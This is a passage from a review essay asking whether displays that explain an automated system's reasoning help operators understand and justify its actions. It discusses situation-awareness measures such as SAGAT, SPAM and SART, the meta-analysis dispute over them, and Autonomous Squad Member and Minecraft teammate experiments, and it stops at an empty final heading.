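# Do explanations of an AI system's reasoning help operators understand and justify its actions?

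## What operators need to understand, and what explanations show them

Many automated systems are supervised by a person who can step in, such as a drone pilot with several aircraft on one screen, a doctor reading a computer's recommendation, or a technician in a plant's control room. Designers often give these people an explanation display, which shows the system's reasons for an action or recommendation in words or graphics. They hope that people who see the reasons will understand the system better and be able to defend what it did. Explanations often raise people's scores on questions about the system, but there is little evidence that they help people justify its actions.

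An operator here is anyone who supervises an automated system or makes decisions with its help, and who can intervene. Operators may have to answer questions about the situation, predict what the system will do, decide when to follow it, and give correct reasons for an action. A display can help with one of these tasks but not the others. For example, an operator may know where a drone will be in five minutes without knowing why it is going there.

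Transparency, a broader term than explanation, means design that lets an operator see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers distinguish the two in different ways. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, treats transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), display transparency shows the system's actions in real time, while explainability provides the logic behind them afterward. The committee believes that people in fast-moving operations decide mostly from the real-time information, and that explanations help later by improving operators' mental models of the system's behavior. If the committee is right, an experiment that quizzes people during a hurried task will miss part of what explanations do.

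### Awareness of the situation, and of the machine

Many studies of operators take their idea of understanding from the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which the National Academies repeat. It has three levels, each building on the one before: perceiving what is there (level 1), comprehending what it means (level 2) and projecting what comes next (level 3). An air traffic controller reaches level 1 by seeing two aircraft at the same height, level 2 by realising that their courses cross, and level 3 by foreseeing that they will pass too close in two minutes.

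Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, used these levels to specify what screens should show. Their model, SAT for short, applies to agents, meaning software or robots that plan and act with some independence. SAT level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account, such as fuel or no-fly zones. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, with the chance of success and the uncertainty in the forecast.

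Chen's group designed the SAT levels, which are kinds of information on a screen, to support Endsley's levels, which are states of a person's mind. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency and Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, goals and actions help the operator perceive what the agent is doing, reasoning helps the operator comprehend it, and predicted outcomes help the operator project what will happen next.

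Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels need not build on each other. Chen and colleagues argued that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning, which is what most people would call the explanation. Under the SAT model, then, an operator can sometimes make a well-informed decision without knowing why the agent chose that action.

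A display can also show reasons visually. In one design in the 2014 report, the vehicles that could reach a target soonest appear as the largest icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. An operator can see at a glance why the planner did not choose the nearest vehicle. Such a display also takes effort to read. Chen and colleagues expected the operator's workload, the mental effort that a task demands, to rise with the amount of information unless the display did some of the calculating.

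Displaying a reason does not ensure that an operator understands it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, counts a text or diagram as an explanation only if it explains something to a particular person, given what that person knows and is trying to do. For example, a fog warning may explain a detour to an experienced pilot but leave a novice wondering why fog matters to a machine with radar.

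### Where the Roundtree scheme puts justification

A scheme from research on robot swarms, in which one person supervises hundreds of simple robots, includes justification, which Endsley's levels and the SAT model leave out. *Transparency: Transitioning From Human–Machine Systems to Human-Swarm Systems* (Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams) collects the factors that affect transparency, or that transparency affects, from work on other kinds of machine. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) uses a subset of those factors, drawn as a map with arrows between them.

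The map divides the factors into direct ones, which shape transparency themselves, and indirect ones, which act through the direct factors. The direct factors with the most connections are explainability, usability and performance. The indirect factors include justification, predictability, workload, timing and situation awareness. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) write in the companion paper, *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, that if a screen shows a swarm's predicted state clearly, the operator needs less time and work to combine information, draw conclusions and justify particular actions.

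Indirect factors can still be important, and it is debatable whether predictability is one of them. Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues, in *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, place predictability directly under transparency, alongside explainability and interpretability. The National Academies adopted a definition that goes further and makes predictability half of transparency.

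Where justification is placed guides what researchers record. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree and colleagues linked the accuracy of quiz answers to understanding, predictability and situation awareness, but not to justification. They linked justification to behaviour such as mouse clicks on the robot groups and their targets. A click suggests that an operator went looking for something, but it is weak evidence that the operator could have given a good reason for the next command.

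Questions about comprehension also don't necessarily require operators to give reasons. One of the level 2 questions in that study was which robot group had majority support for a given target. An operator could answer it correctly from the numbers on the screen without being able to say why the robots favoured that target.

### Three things called justification

Part of the difficulty is that the word covers three different achievements.

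In one sense of justification, operators have grounds for their own commands. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for people who build and use AI systems, uses this sense when it says that the main purpose of an explanation is to help users soundly justify their own decisions. Biran and McKeown (2017) make a related point in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, where they write that a prediction is of limited use to people who cannot justify their trust in it. Leaving a system alone is also a decision, and an operator can have good or bad grounds for it.

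An operator may also be able to state the consideration that led the system to act, which philosophers call a motivating reason. Such a statement is true only if that consideration actually produced the action. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that popular explanation software is supposed to identify motivating reasons but usually fails. One such program, LIME, takes a single decision by a complex model and fits a much simpler formula that gives the same result for that case. Like a straight line touching a curve at one point, the formula matches the model there and diverges from it elsewhere. An explanation is called faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. An operator who repeats an unfaithful explanation gives a false reason, even if they sincerely believe it.

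Finally, an operator may be able to show that the action was right. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, says that a justification tells us why a decision is good, and need not describe how anyone reached it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. One of their examples is a credit model that starts every applicant at a risk score of 0.4. For one applicant, low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.8, which is over the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan. The sum fully explains the score, but no further arithmetic of this kind will settle whether a bank ought to refuse people on those grounds. According to Tajouri and colleagues, the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act call for information about how systems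 reach decisions, but neither explicitly requires a justification.

A person can manage one of the three without the others. Babic and colleagues describe a man who gives blood to find out whether he has a certain infection, because donating is less bother than seeing his doctor. We can state his reason exactly, but it is a bad one, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting patients at risk. In their contrasting example, an appeal judge reviews a trial judge's written reasons and asks whether they are sound. What really moved the trial judge does not matter, with rare exceptions such as a bribe.

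Sources disagree about how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of any justification, which must also show why the decision was right and just. Babic and colleagues hold that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that people should ask for justification instead. Their argument is strongest for cases like the ones they chose, such as a queue for donated kidneys, where a review body can look at the whole pattern of outcomes. It is weaker for an operator who has a few minutes to judge what one machine did in an unusual situation. Whether a detour is right often depends on whether the reading that caused it was good, and an operator who does not know the cause does not know which reading to check. The two kinds of justification are still different, but the true reason for an action can be useful evidence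 about whether it was right.

According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, many expert systems, the rule-based advice programs of early AI, explained themselves by printing the rules they had applied. This proved inadequate, so developers turned to justifications, meaning arguments about why the system had made a particular decision. Researchers argued that these led to better adoption, but the same review warns that they can drift towards persuasion. A display that argues convincingly for everything the system does will make its mistakes look justified too.

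### A drone turns away from a storm

In an invented example, a drone is carrying blood samples from a clinic to a hospital when a storm forms near its direct route, and the drone turns north. The operator, who is also watching five other drones, can let it continue, order it back to the direct route or call it home. Her screen might take any of four forms.

With no explanation, she sees the drone's position and heading on a plain map, its battery level and the words "route changed".

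When the system gives a one-line reason, the screen also shows "storm ahead". Chen and colleagues described a route-planning agent, RoboLeader, that gave messages of this length, such as "Dense Fog ahead".

A pop-up lets her compare the two routes. The direct route takes 18 minutes, passes 2 km from the storm and ends with 35% of the battery left. The northern route takes 27 minutes, stays 14 km clear and ends with 22%. The operating rules require 10 km of clearance and a 20% reserve.

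A predicted path appears as a dashed line ahead of the drone, marked at five-minute intervals, inside a band that widens as the forecast becomes less certain. The path is a predictability cue, which is anything in a system's display or behaviour that helps an operator foresee the system's next state.

| Display | Awareness questions it could support | Grounds for her own command | Why the drone turned | Whether turning was right |
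|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Level 1: where is it, and how much battery is left? | Only general ones, such as a good past record | No | No |
| One-line reason | Level 1, and level 2: what does the turn mean? | Some | Yes, if the line is faithful | Barely: a storm is a reason to turn, but how close is it? |
| Pop-up of compared routes | Level 2: what does each route cost? Part of level 3: when will it land, and with what reserve? | Strong | Only by inference | Yes, against the stated rules, if the figures are correct |
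| Predicted path | Level 3: where will it be in ten minutes? | Strong if the path crosses somewhere it should not | No | In part, from where it leads |

The pop-up is the most detailed of the four, but it lists the consequences of each route without showing which of them determined the choice. The planner might have turned north only to avoid a gap in radio coverage, regardless of the storm, and the figures would be the same. The pop-up also compares only two routes, so it cannot show that turning north was better than landing and waiting. Some pop-ups give no reasons at all. Those in the Roundtree experiments showed information about the state of the swarm, such as how many robots supported each target.

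The predicted path has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It may be the best of the four for deciding whether to intervene, because an operator who sees the path cross an airfield has an excellent reason to call the drone back, even if she doesn't know why the planner chose that route.

Small changes to the story show that one kind of justification can be present without another. Suppose the storm report was three hours old and the sky has since cleared. The operator who read "storm ahead" can state truthfully why the drone turned, but the turn was a mistake. RoboLeader's fullest messages added the age of the report, which she would need. Or suppose she left the drone alone because her procedures require her to accept any detour that keeps a 20% reserve. She has grounds for her decision but knows nothing about the drone's reasons.

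Suppose the planner actually turned the drone because of the radio gap, and separate software wrote "storm ahead" because it found a storm on the map. The northern route is still right because it meets both rules, but the operator's account of why the drone took it is false. If a researcher asks her why the drone turned and uses the display as the answer key, the researcher will mark her false answer correct.

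## How understanding and justification are measured

Whether a researcher notices a false answer like the drone operator's depends on the test. Most tests of operators come from research on situation awareness. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) counted 38 such tests in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a survey of 14 systematic reviews that together covered at least 477 studies. The most important for explanation displays are quizzes during the task, questionnaires after it, and exercises in predicting what the system will do. Some researchers also log what operators click. None of these methods requires operators to justify their actions.

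### Quizzes with the screen blanked

In a freeze probe, the researcher stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screen and asks the operator about the situation. The standard form is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. An operator supervising six drones might have to say how much battery the third has left (level 1), whether any drone is too close to a storm (level 2) and which will land next (level 3). The researcher checks each answer against the true state of the simulation and calculates the share of right answers at each level.

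Moens and colleagues recommend giving operators three to five practice trials first. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into a trial and later ones at random, three to six minutes apart, so that operators can't prepare for them. Each scenario should have at least two or three freezes, each lasting no more than two minutes and including 10 to 15 questions. They also recommend reporting each level separately, because a display might help people see where a drone is while distracting them from where it is going, and a single total would hide both effects.

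Researchers often adapt the SAGAT procedure for practical reasons. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, people in a flight simulator answered 38 questions on paper in six batches, facing away from the instruments. The simulation froze at fixed points for up to five minutes, and the researchers added the correct answers into one score. Such changes seem to affect the results. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT scores showed the difference that theory predicted in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the method as intended.

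Researchers call that percentage sensitivity, and calculating it assumes that the theory was right. If a new display did not affect awareness, and SAGAT correctly showed no change, the study would still count against SAGAT.

People disagree about how much the freezes disturb the task. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) calls the test highly intrusive because it interrupts people's work, but Moens and colleagues cite a review in which none of 11 studies found that the test harmed performance or raised workload. It is less clear whether the questions change awareness itself. An operator asked at the first freeze which rule caused a detour will probably read the explanation display more closely for the rest of the session than she would at work.

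The format also affects what researchers can ask. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* used three multiple-choice questions per level, each with two to four options, so someone guessing would get between a quarter and a half of them right. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a good SAGAT question is relevant, clear and easy to mark. "How far is the drone from the storm?" easily meets these criteria, but "Was the drone right to turn?" is hard to mark because two experts could disagree about the answer. Researchers who want to know an operator's reasons usually have to collect them in the operator's own words and score them separately.

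### Quizzes with the screen on

A real-time probe questions operators while the task continues and the display stays visible. The best-known version is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which UC San Diego's *Situational Awareness*, a guide to the main measures, credits to Durso and colleagues in 1998. Operators get one question at a time, sometimes from a colleague who is helping the researcher, and can delay answering until they are ready. The researcher records whether the answer is right and how long it took. The answer may be on the screen, so a quick reply suggests that the operator already knew it or knew where to look.

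Writing good probes takes some work. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* studied air traffic controllers who run an airport remotely, using screens. The researchers broke the job into steps, such as those for handling a departing aircraft, labelled each step with one of Endsley's levels, and wrote questions to match.

SPAM suits settings where nobody can stop the work, but its scores are harder to interpret. They correlate with workload in some studies, and when operators postpone questions until a quiet moment, their scores reflect their awareness in quiet moments. Moens and colleagues put its sensitivity at 64%, well below SAGAT's. Although the task keeps running, six of 15 studies found that SPAM hurt performance or raised workload. One study in construction, however, found it less intrusive than SAGAT.

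Explanation displays raise a more basic problem, because an operator asked "Why did drone 3 turn?" can read the reason off the screen. The researcher then learns how quickly she found the message, which is useful for evaluating the display, but little about what she understood before looking.

### Asking operators to rate themselves

The easiest method is to ask people how well they understood. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. They do this after the task, and the score combines the ratings. Studies of explanations often use simpler items, such as "I understood the system". *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) describes one scale that includes an item on whether the user understands how the algorithm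 works.

These ratings are a poor measure of what people know. In most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover, SART scores had no significant correlation with SAGAT or SPAM scores. One study used a quiz called QUASA, in which people answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. People with higher SART scores tended to be more confident but less accurate. People who have just done well also tend to rate their awareness highly, even if they missed a great deal.

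Self-ratings are still worth collecting as a measure of confidence. If an explanation display raises operators' self-ratings but not their quiz scores, they have become more confident without understanding more, and confident people are less likely to check the system's actions.

### Predicting the system

Researchers can also describe a case and ask a person what the system will do next. A harder question is whether that action would change if an input were different, for example if the storm were 5 km further south. Sanneman and Shah call both forward simulation. They also describe backward reasoning, in which the person starts from a desired outcome and works out what would have to be different to get it, such as how much more battery the drone would need before the planner allowed a longer route.

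An advantage of prediction tasks over quizzes is that the researcher can get the right answer by running the system. This helps when an explanation is false, like the "storm ahead" message for a turn that was really caused by a gap in radio coverage. The researcher can give the planner a route with a storm and full radio coverage. The drone flies straight on, but an operator who believed the message predicts a turn, and the researcher can tell from the wrong prediction that the explanation was bad.

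Different ways of testing people on the same system can disagree. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, studied how well people grasped an agent's reward function, the formula that scores each situation the agent might reach. A common form is

R(s) = ωᵀΦ(s)

where Φ(s) lists the features of situation s and ω holds the weight of each feature. For example, a rover might gain 5 points for sampling a damp rock and lose 1 for each minute of driving. A damp rock three minutes away is then worth 2 points, and one seven minutes away is worth −2, so the rover should leave the more distant rock alone.

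The experiments used explanations that simplified the reward function by grouping its features. The researchers measured how much information each explanation lost as distortion, the error in predicting a reward from the simplified version. They tested people's understanding of what the agent values (the feature-based measure) and how it should behave (the policy-based measure). Both measures correlated with distortion in a task about navigating a grid. Only the feature-based measure did in a task about collecting coloured samples, where the explanations needed more complicated graphics. In that task, there would have been no sign from the policy-based measure alone that less distorted explanations worked better. Sanneman and colleagues also note that few measures of people's understanding of AI have themselves been validated in experiments.

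Operators can sometimes predict a system's actions from habit alone. If a drone turns north every afternoon, its operator will soon predict the turn without knowing its cause. An operator may also understand a system's reasons and still predict its next action wrongly, because, as Sanneman and Shah note, getting from the reasons to the action often takes calculations that people can't do by hand or in the time available.

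### Clicks and glances

Software can log every window an operator opens without interrupting anyone. Roundtree and colleagues linked this kind of record to justification in their swarm experiments. Suppose the log shows that an operator opened the route comparison and closed it six seconds later. It doesn't show whether she read it and found good grounds for her next command, was looking for something else, or opened the wrong window.

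The number of clicks is also hard to interpret. An operator who already understands the detour has no reason to open the window, while a confused one may open it four times. A better display could therefore produce either more clicks or fewer. The log does record when the information was in front of the operator. This can be valuable negative evidence, because someone who never opened the window cannot have got her reasons from it.

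*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) compared viewing information with having to process it. Participants judged whether conditions were safe enough to attempt a landing. One group only viewed three screens of information, while another had to answer questions about the screens, which was meant to make them process each source at least minimally. A click log would show little difference between the two groups, even if one had taken in more of the information.

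Eye tracking is more precise than a click log because it shows where on the screen a person looked and for how long, but it has a similar limit. Moens and colleagues conclude that it captures only level 1 awareness and that workload and emotion also affect the measurements.

### Reading an answer off the screen

The biggest problem in testing explanation displays is that they may contain the answers to the test questions. A researcher might give half of a group of operators a new display that shows a message whenever a drone changes course, such as "Direct route passes 2 km from storm. Minimum 10 km. Shortest permitted route chosen." The other half would see only the new path. Both groups would then answer two questions.

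1. How far must a drone stay from a storm?
2. Another drone's direct route passes 12 km from a storm. A detour would pass 20 km away and take eight minutes longer. Which route will the drone take?

The answer to question 1 is on the display. Operators without the display can't know it unless it came up in training, so even a very large difference between the groups could show only that the operators with the display read the answer there. If the screen goes blank before the question is asked, the question also tests whether those operators can remember a number for about a minute.

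Question 2 takes more thought because the operator has to apply the information in the message to a drone it didn't mention, which psychologists call transfer. The drone will fly direct, because 12 km is more than the minimum and the planner chooses the shortest permitted route. An operator who learned only that drones avoid storms will choose the detour.

One question of this kind is not enough, since a guess has an even chance of being right. The researcher should also ask about a storm 8 km from the direct route, where the drone will turn. The operator with the crude idea gets the 8 km case right and the 12 km case wrong, which shows what she believes. The explanation should be hidden in both cases, because if the display shows the planner's choice for the new drone, question 2 becomes another reading test.

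Reading a figure off the display is a useful skill. In an emergency, an operator who can find the right figure in two seconds may not need to understand much else. But a gain on questions like the first one shows only that the display is legible. A correct answer to question 2 doesn't show that an operator can justify the detour either, because they could give it without knowing whether 10 km is a sensible limit.

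### Choosing questions before building the display

Researchers can decide what operators need to know before writing test questions, so that they don't quiz people on whatever happens to be on the screen. Sanneman and Shah recommend doing this with goal-directed task analysis, a method from Endsley's work. The researcher lists the operator's main goals, divides them into smaller ones, identifies the decisions each requires, and writes down the information needed for every decision at each level of awareness. That list guides both the design of the explanations and the questions in a SAGAT-style test.

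The SAFE-AI framework adapts Endsley's levels to knowledge of an AI system. Level 1 covers what the system did or is doing. Level 2 covers why, and what the behavior means for the system's goals. Level 3 covers what the system will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what would have to change for it to act differently. SAFE-AI resembles the SAT model but starts from the person's needs rather than the information the agent has. It also puts the agent's goals at level 2, because goals help explain actions, and adds "what if" cases to level 3.

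Sanneman and Shah illustrate the method with an imaginary rover looking for water on another planet. An engineer watches over its health and a scientist over its experiments, so the two need different information and should get different quizzes. They suggest three questions for the engineer while the rover drives between sites:

- What is the battery level now? (level 1)
- How much power does the rover need to reach the next site? (level 2)
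- Does it have enough to get there and do the experiment? (level 3)

These questions are sensible for someone who has to keep a rover running, but the engineer could answer all three without knowing why the rover chose that site. The framework defines level 2 as knowing why the system acted, yet the answer to the level 2 question is a quantity.

The levels also don't distinguish questions that test reading from questions that test transfer. Sanneman and Shah argue that designers should sometimes show level 3 information directly, since people can't always work it out. That is good advice for a control room, but once the screen shows "enough battery for next experiment", people can read off the answer to the level 3 question as easily as the answer to the level 1 question.

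The method could cover justification if researchers listed it as one of the operator's goals. An engineer who may have to explain the loss of a rover to an inquiry needs to know why it took its route and which alternatives it rejected. The analysis would then produce questions about both, as it does about the battery. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), which applies the framework to self-driving cars, proposes letting people ask the car's explanation interface trick questions. This would test the explanations themselves, which is worth doing before testing passengers on them.

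### Do awareness scores predict performance?

Researchers often treat a higher awareness score as a sign that operators will do their jobs better. Endsley tested this in a meta-analysis of 243 studies comparing two measures of situation awareness, SAGAT and SPAM. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), a reply to critics of the field, cites her result that 89% of studies with objective measures found them predictive of performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. Squaring that correlation shows that about 21% of the variation in performance is associated with variation in awareness.

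Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to how she reached these numbers. A study received the top score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, even if many others were not. She then left out of the average every correlation that was not at least marginally significant. The typical study had 24 participants, so a correlation had to be at least about 0.27 to be included.

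The scoring also favours studies that run many tests. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that if the true correlation were 0.29, a study of 24 people would have a 41% chance of finding it significant in a single test. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%. We would therefore expect a large majority of studies to count as "predictive" even if the relationship were fairly modest.

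Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and included all 241 reported correlations, which lowered the average from 0.46 to 0.29. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the differences in performance. Fourteen of the papers also mentioned or implied another 139 results without giving usable figures, typically because the results weren't significant, so even 0.29 may be too high. The researchers acknowledged that they had reanalysed Endsley's selection of papers without searching for new ones.

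A broader meta-analysis led by Bakdash did search the literature systematically. It covered 77 papers and ten measures of awareness, and the average of 678 correlations between awareness and performance was 0.26. Individual results could plausibly fall between −0.15 and 0.60, so in some settings people with higher awareness scores might perform slightly worse. More recently, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found a moderate positive association with performance.

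Endsley argues that not all awareness is relevant to all performance, and *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* makes the same objection to Bakdash's work. The objection is reasonable, since knowing the wind speed need not help anyone notice a failing battery, and averaging over unrelated pairs of awareness and performance measures will lower the correlation. But Endsley's analysis used statistical significance to select the relevant pairs, which makes it nearly impossible for the theory to fail. A fair test would name the relevant pairs before data collection. Goal-directed task analysis is well suited to producing that list because it links each question to a decision.

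The dispute matters less for choosing between SAGAT and SPAM. Endsley's averages for the two were close, at 0.46 and 0.41, so the case for SAGAT rests mainly on its greater sensitivity. Bakdash and colleagues suspected that the sensitivity figures had similar problems but did not examine them in detail. Moens and colleagues still call SAGAT the current gold standard, while noting that the evidence for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, though these draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers. However, SAGAT scores did not predict performance in sport. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency, or how strongly answers to its questions correlate, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Many researchers regard 0.7 as the minimum.

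For someone testing an explanation display, the size of the correlation matters more than who is right about the method. Suppose a display raised awareness scores by a full standard deviation, which would be a big improvement. With a correlation of 0.26, we would expect performance to rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only if awareness caused the whole relationship. An effect that small would be easy to miss in an experiment with 24 people. Researchers who want to know whether operators decide better have to record decisions directly, for example by counting how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

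## Laboratory experiments that quiz people about an AI teammate

Designers expect explanations to improve operators' awareness, and better awareness to improve decisions. Few researchers have used a quiz to test whether explanations improve awareness. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five experiments that varied how much people saw of an agent's plans and reasoning, and only one measured situation awareness.

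That experiment was part of a US Army project on the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. People who saw the robot's predictions scored higher on comprehension and projection. In an earlier experiment in the project, people whose displays showed more information did no better than the others. Much of the difference between the two results seems to come from the questions participants were asked.

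### Fuller displays, similar scores

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested 45 students, 15 on each of three displays. The students watched a robot's icon follow a fixed path across a map in six scenarios.

The status display had four icons, for the robot's battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception. Each turned from green to yellow or red as that system's condition worsened. The zone display added coloured areas to the map. A red area could mean enemy shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, and a green one could mean supporting fire, clear signals or easy ground. The prediction display added a second set of icons for the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route, and used opacity to mark areas the robot was uncertain about.

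The researchers asked eight questions three times in each scenario, so every student answered each question 18 times. These are the average scores:

| Question | Status display | Zone display | Prediction display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green now? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources fell last? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is the least concern for the robot? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
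| How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| When did the status icons last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last cross? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why did the resources fall? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The status display had no hazard zones, so the students who used it could not see the answers to the questions in the last three rows. Strictly, they should have replied "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues decided that it was unfair to mark them on this basis and left the three questions out of the comparison between all the groups. Scores on the "why" question rose from 31% to 86% mostly because only one of the two screens contained the answer.

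The researchers also dropped the question about stops, which was not about the robot, for statistical reasons. On the remaining four questions, the groups averaged 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%. A combined test was significant (p = 0.014), so the pattern of answers varied with the display, but no display was significantly better than another on any single question. A separate comparison of the zone and prediction displays on six questions found no significant difference (p = 0.978).

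Only one of the eight questions asks for a reason, and it asks why the robot lost resources. The robot was following a fixed path, so it had no decisions to explain. The "why" question also overlaps heavily with the question before it. Scores on the two correlated at 0.82 among students who could see the zones, presumably because students who remembered that the robot had just crossed a jamming zone also knew why its communications had got worse.

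None of the questions was about the future, so studying the predicted icons could not have raised a student's score. Few students seem to have studied them. When the researchers asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 students with the prediction display named the current status icons, three named the zones and nobody named the predicted icons. With the zone display, 11 of 15 had named the zones. Adding predictions may have led students to return to the simplest information on the screen.

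*The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015) also reported that extra information did not support awareness. The same four researchers wrote both reports in the same year, possibly about the same students, so this may not be separate evidence.

### Gains once the robot's predictions appear

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, gave 60 people the busier job of keeping track of the robot while looking out for threats in a virtual environment. The robot now made choices when it met an obstacle, such as going around it or taking cover.

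Each participant used four displays, in varying order. The basic display showed the robot's location, resources and goal, and its estimate of what the soldiers were doing. The motive display added an icon for the main reason for the robot's action, such as saving time or saving resources. The prediction display added the expected result, with one to three red blocks showing how much of a resource the action would use. The uncertainty display made some of these blocks half-transparent. For example, one solid and one half-transparent block meant that the robot predicted low use but that moderate use was possible.

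When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and people answered questions about its status (level 1), its reasoning (level 2) and the outcomes it predicted (level 3). Level 1 scores were similar on all four displays. Level 2 scores were higher with the prediction display than with the motive display, and level 3 scores were higher with the prediction display than with either the motive or the basic display. Scores on the display that added uncertainty did not differ significantly from those on any other.

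*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016), which appears to cover the same experiment, concluded that people maintained awareness best when they saw predictions as well as actions and reasons. That fairly describes which display did best, but it could give the wrong impression about reasons. According to Bhaskara, the only significant difference at level 2 was between the prediction and motive displays. People who saw the robot's motive did not do significantly better on questions about its reasoning than people who had only the basic display.

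This is odd, since the motive icon should have answered at least some of those questions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that the basic display already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, so part of the explanation may be that the motive icon had little to add. Or people who were busy looking for threats may not have thought about the motive until they saw the downside. The trade-off is easier to grasp when three red blocks appear next to an icon that means "saving time".

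The gains were also modest. The effect sizes in the same paper imply that the choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores.

### Why the two squad-member experiments disagree

The later experiment was much better at detecting small effects. With 15 people in each group, a difference between two displays must be about one standard deviation, which is very large, for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 60 people who all use both displays, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations is enough, assuming each person's two scores correlate at 0.5. Boyce and colleagues thought their results would serve best as a pilot study.

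The small groups are probably not the only reason the experiment found no benefit. The students with the most information had the lowest average on the four questions that everyone could answer. That may be chance, but if fuller displays had helped, we would expect those students to score a little higher, even if the difference was too small to be reliable.

A more convincing explanation is that the questions were different. In 2015 the predictions could not help with any question. The later researchers wrote questions for each level of awareness, so the predictions could help, but this also made the level 3 result easier to get. People with the prediction display had just seen the outcomes they were asked about, while people with the basic or motive display had to work them out. Some of the gain therefore comes from remembering what was on the screen, as with the drone operator who can recite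 the minimum distance from a storm.

The way the display showed predictions also changed. The 2015 display used the same set of status icons for the present and the future, and Boyce and colleagues suggested making the two less alike. By the later experiment, the project had developed a panel of user-tested icons that people could read at a glance. Better presentation of the same information could explain some of the improvement, and neither experiment can separate that effect from the value of the information itself.

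### Showing people the robot's actual rules

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, by Rohan Paleja and colleagues, describes two experiments in which some people saw a robot's complete decision rules, a much longer explanation than an icon for "time" or "resources". A person and a robot worked together on a house in the video game Minecraft. The robot could fetch wood and stone and make some tools and parts, but only the person could build.

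The rules were two decision trees, which are flow charts of simple tests. The first tree predicted what the person was doing, and the second used this prediction to choose the robot's next action. Each tree was two tests deep and had four possible results. A tree of this size might check whether the person is crafting and then whether the robot has a pickaxe. The first tree stayed the same throughout, while the second had five versions, one for each stage of the building work.

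The researchers wrote the trees by hand and programmed the robot to follow them, so the display was a faithful explanation, unlike the drone's false "storm ahead" message. The display highlighted the branch the robot was using.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions. The no-explanation condition showed the game from both the person's and the robot's point of view. The status-line condition added short phrases such as "Mine Andesite Stone" and "Human is Building", and the tree-display condition showed the full trees. A freeze probe interrupted the viewers every two minutes.

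Level 1 scores did not differ significantly between the conditions. The status line raised level 2 scores, and the tree raised them more. Only the tree raised level 3 scores above those of people who had no explanation.

The gain was clearer at level 2 than at level 3. The published level 2 statistics imply a Kendall's W of about 0.36, where 0 means that people's scores ranked the displays in no consistent order and 1 means that everyone's scores ranked them the same way. At level 3, the display accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores after removing differences between people, which is close to the modest effect in the squad-member experiment.

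### What people could read off the tree

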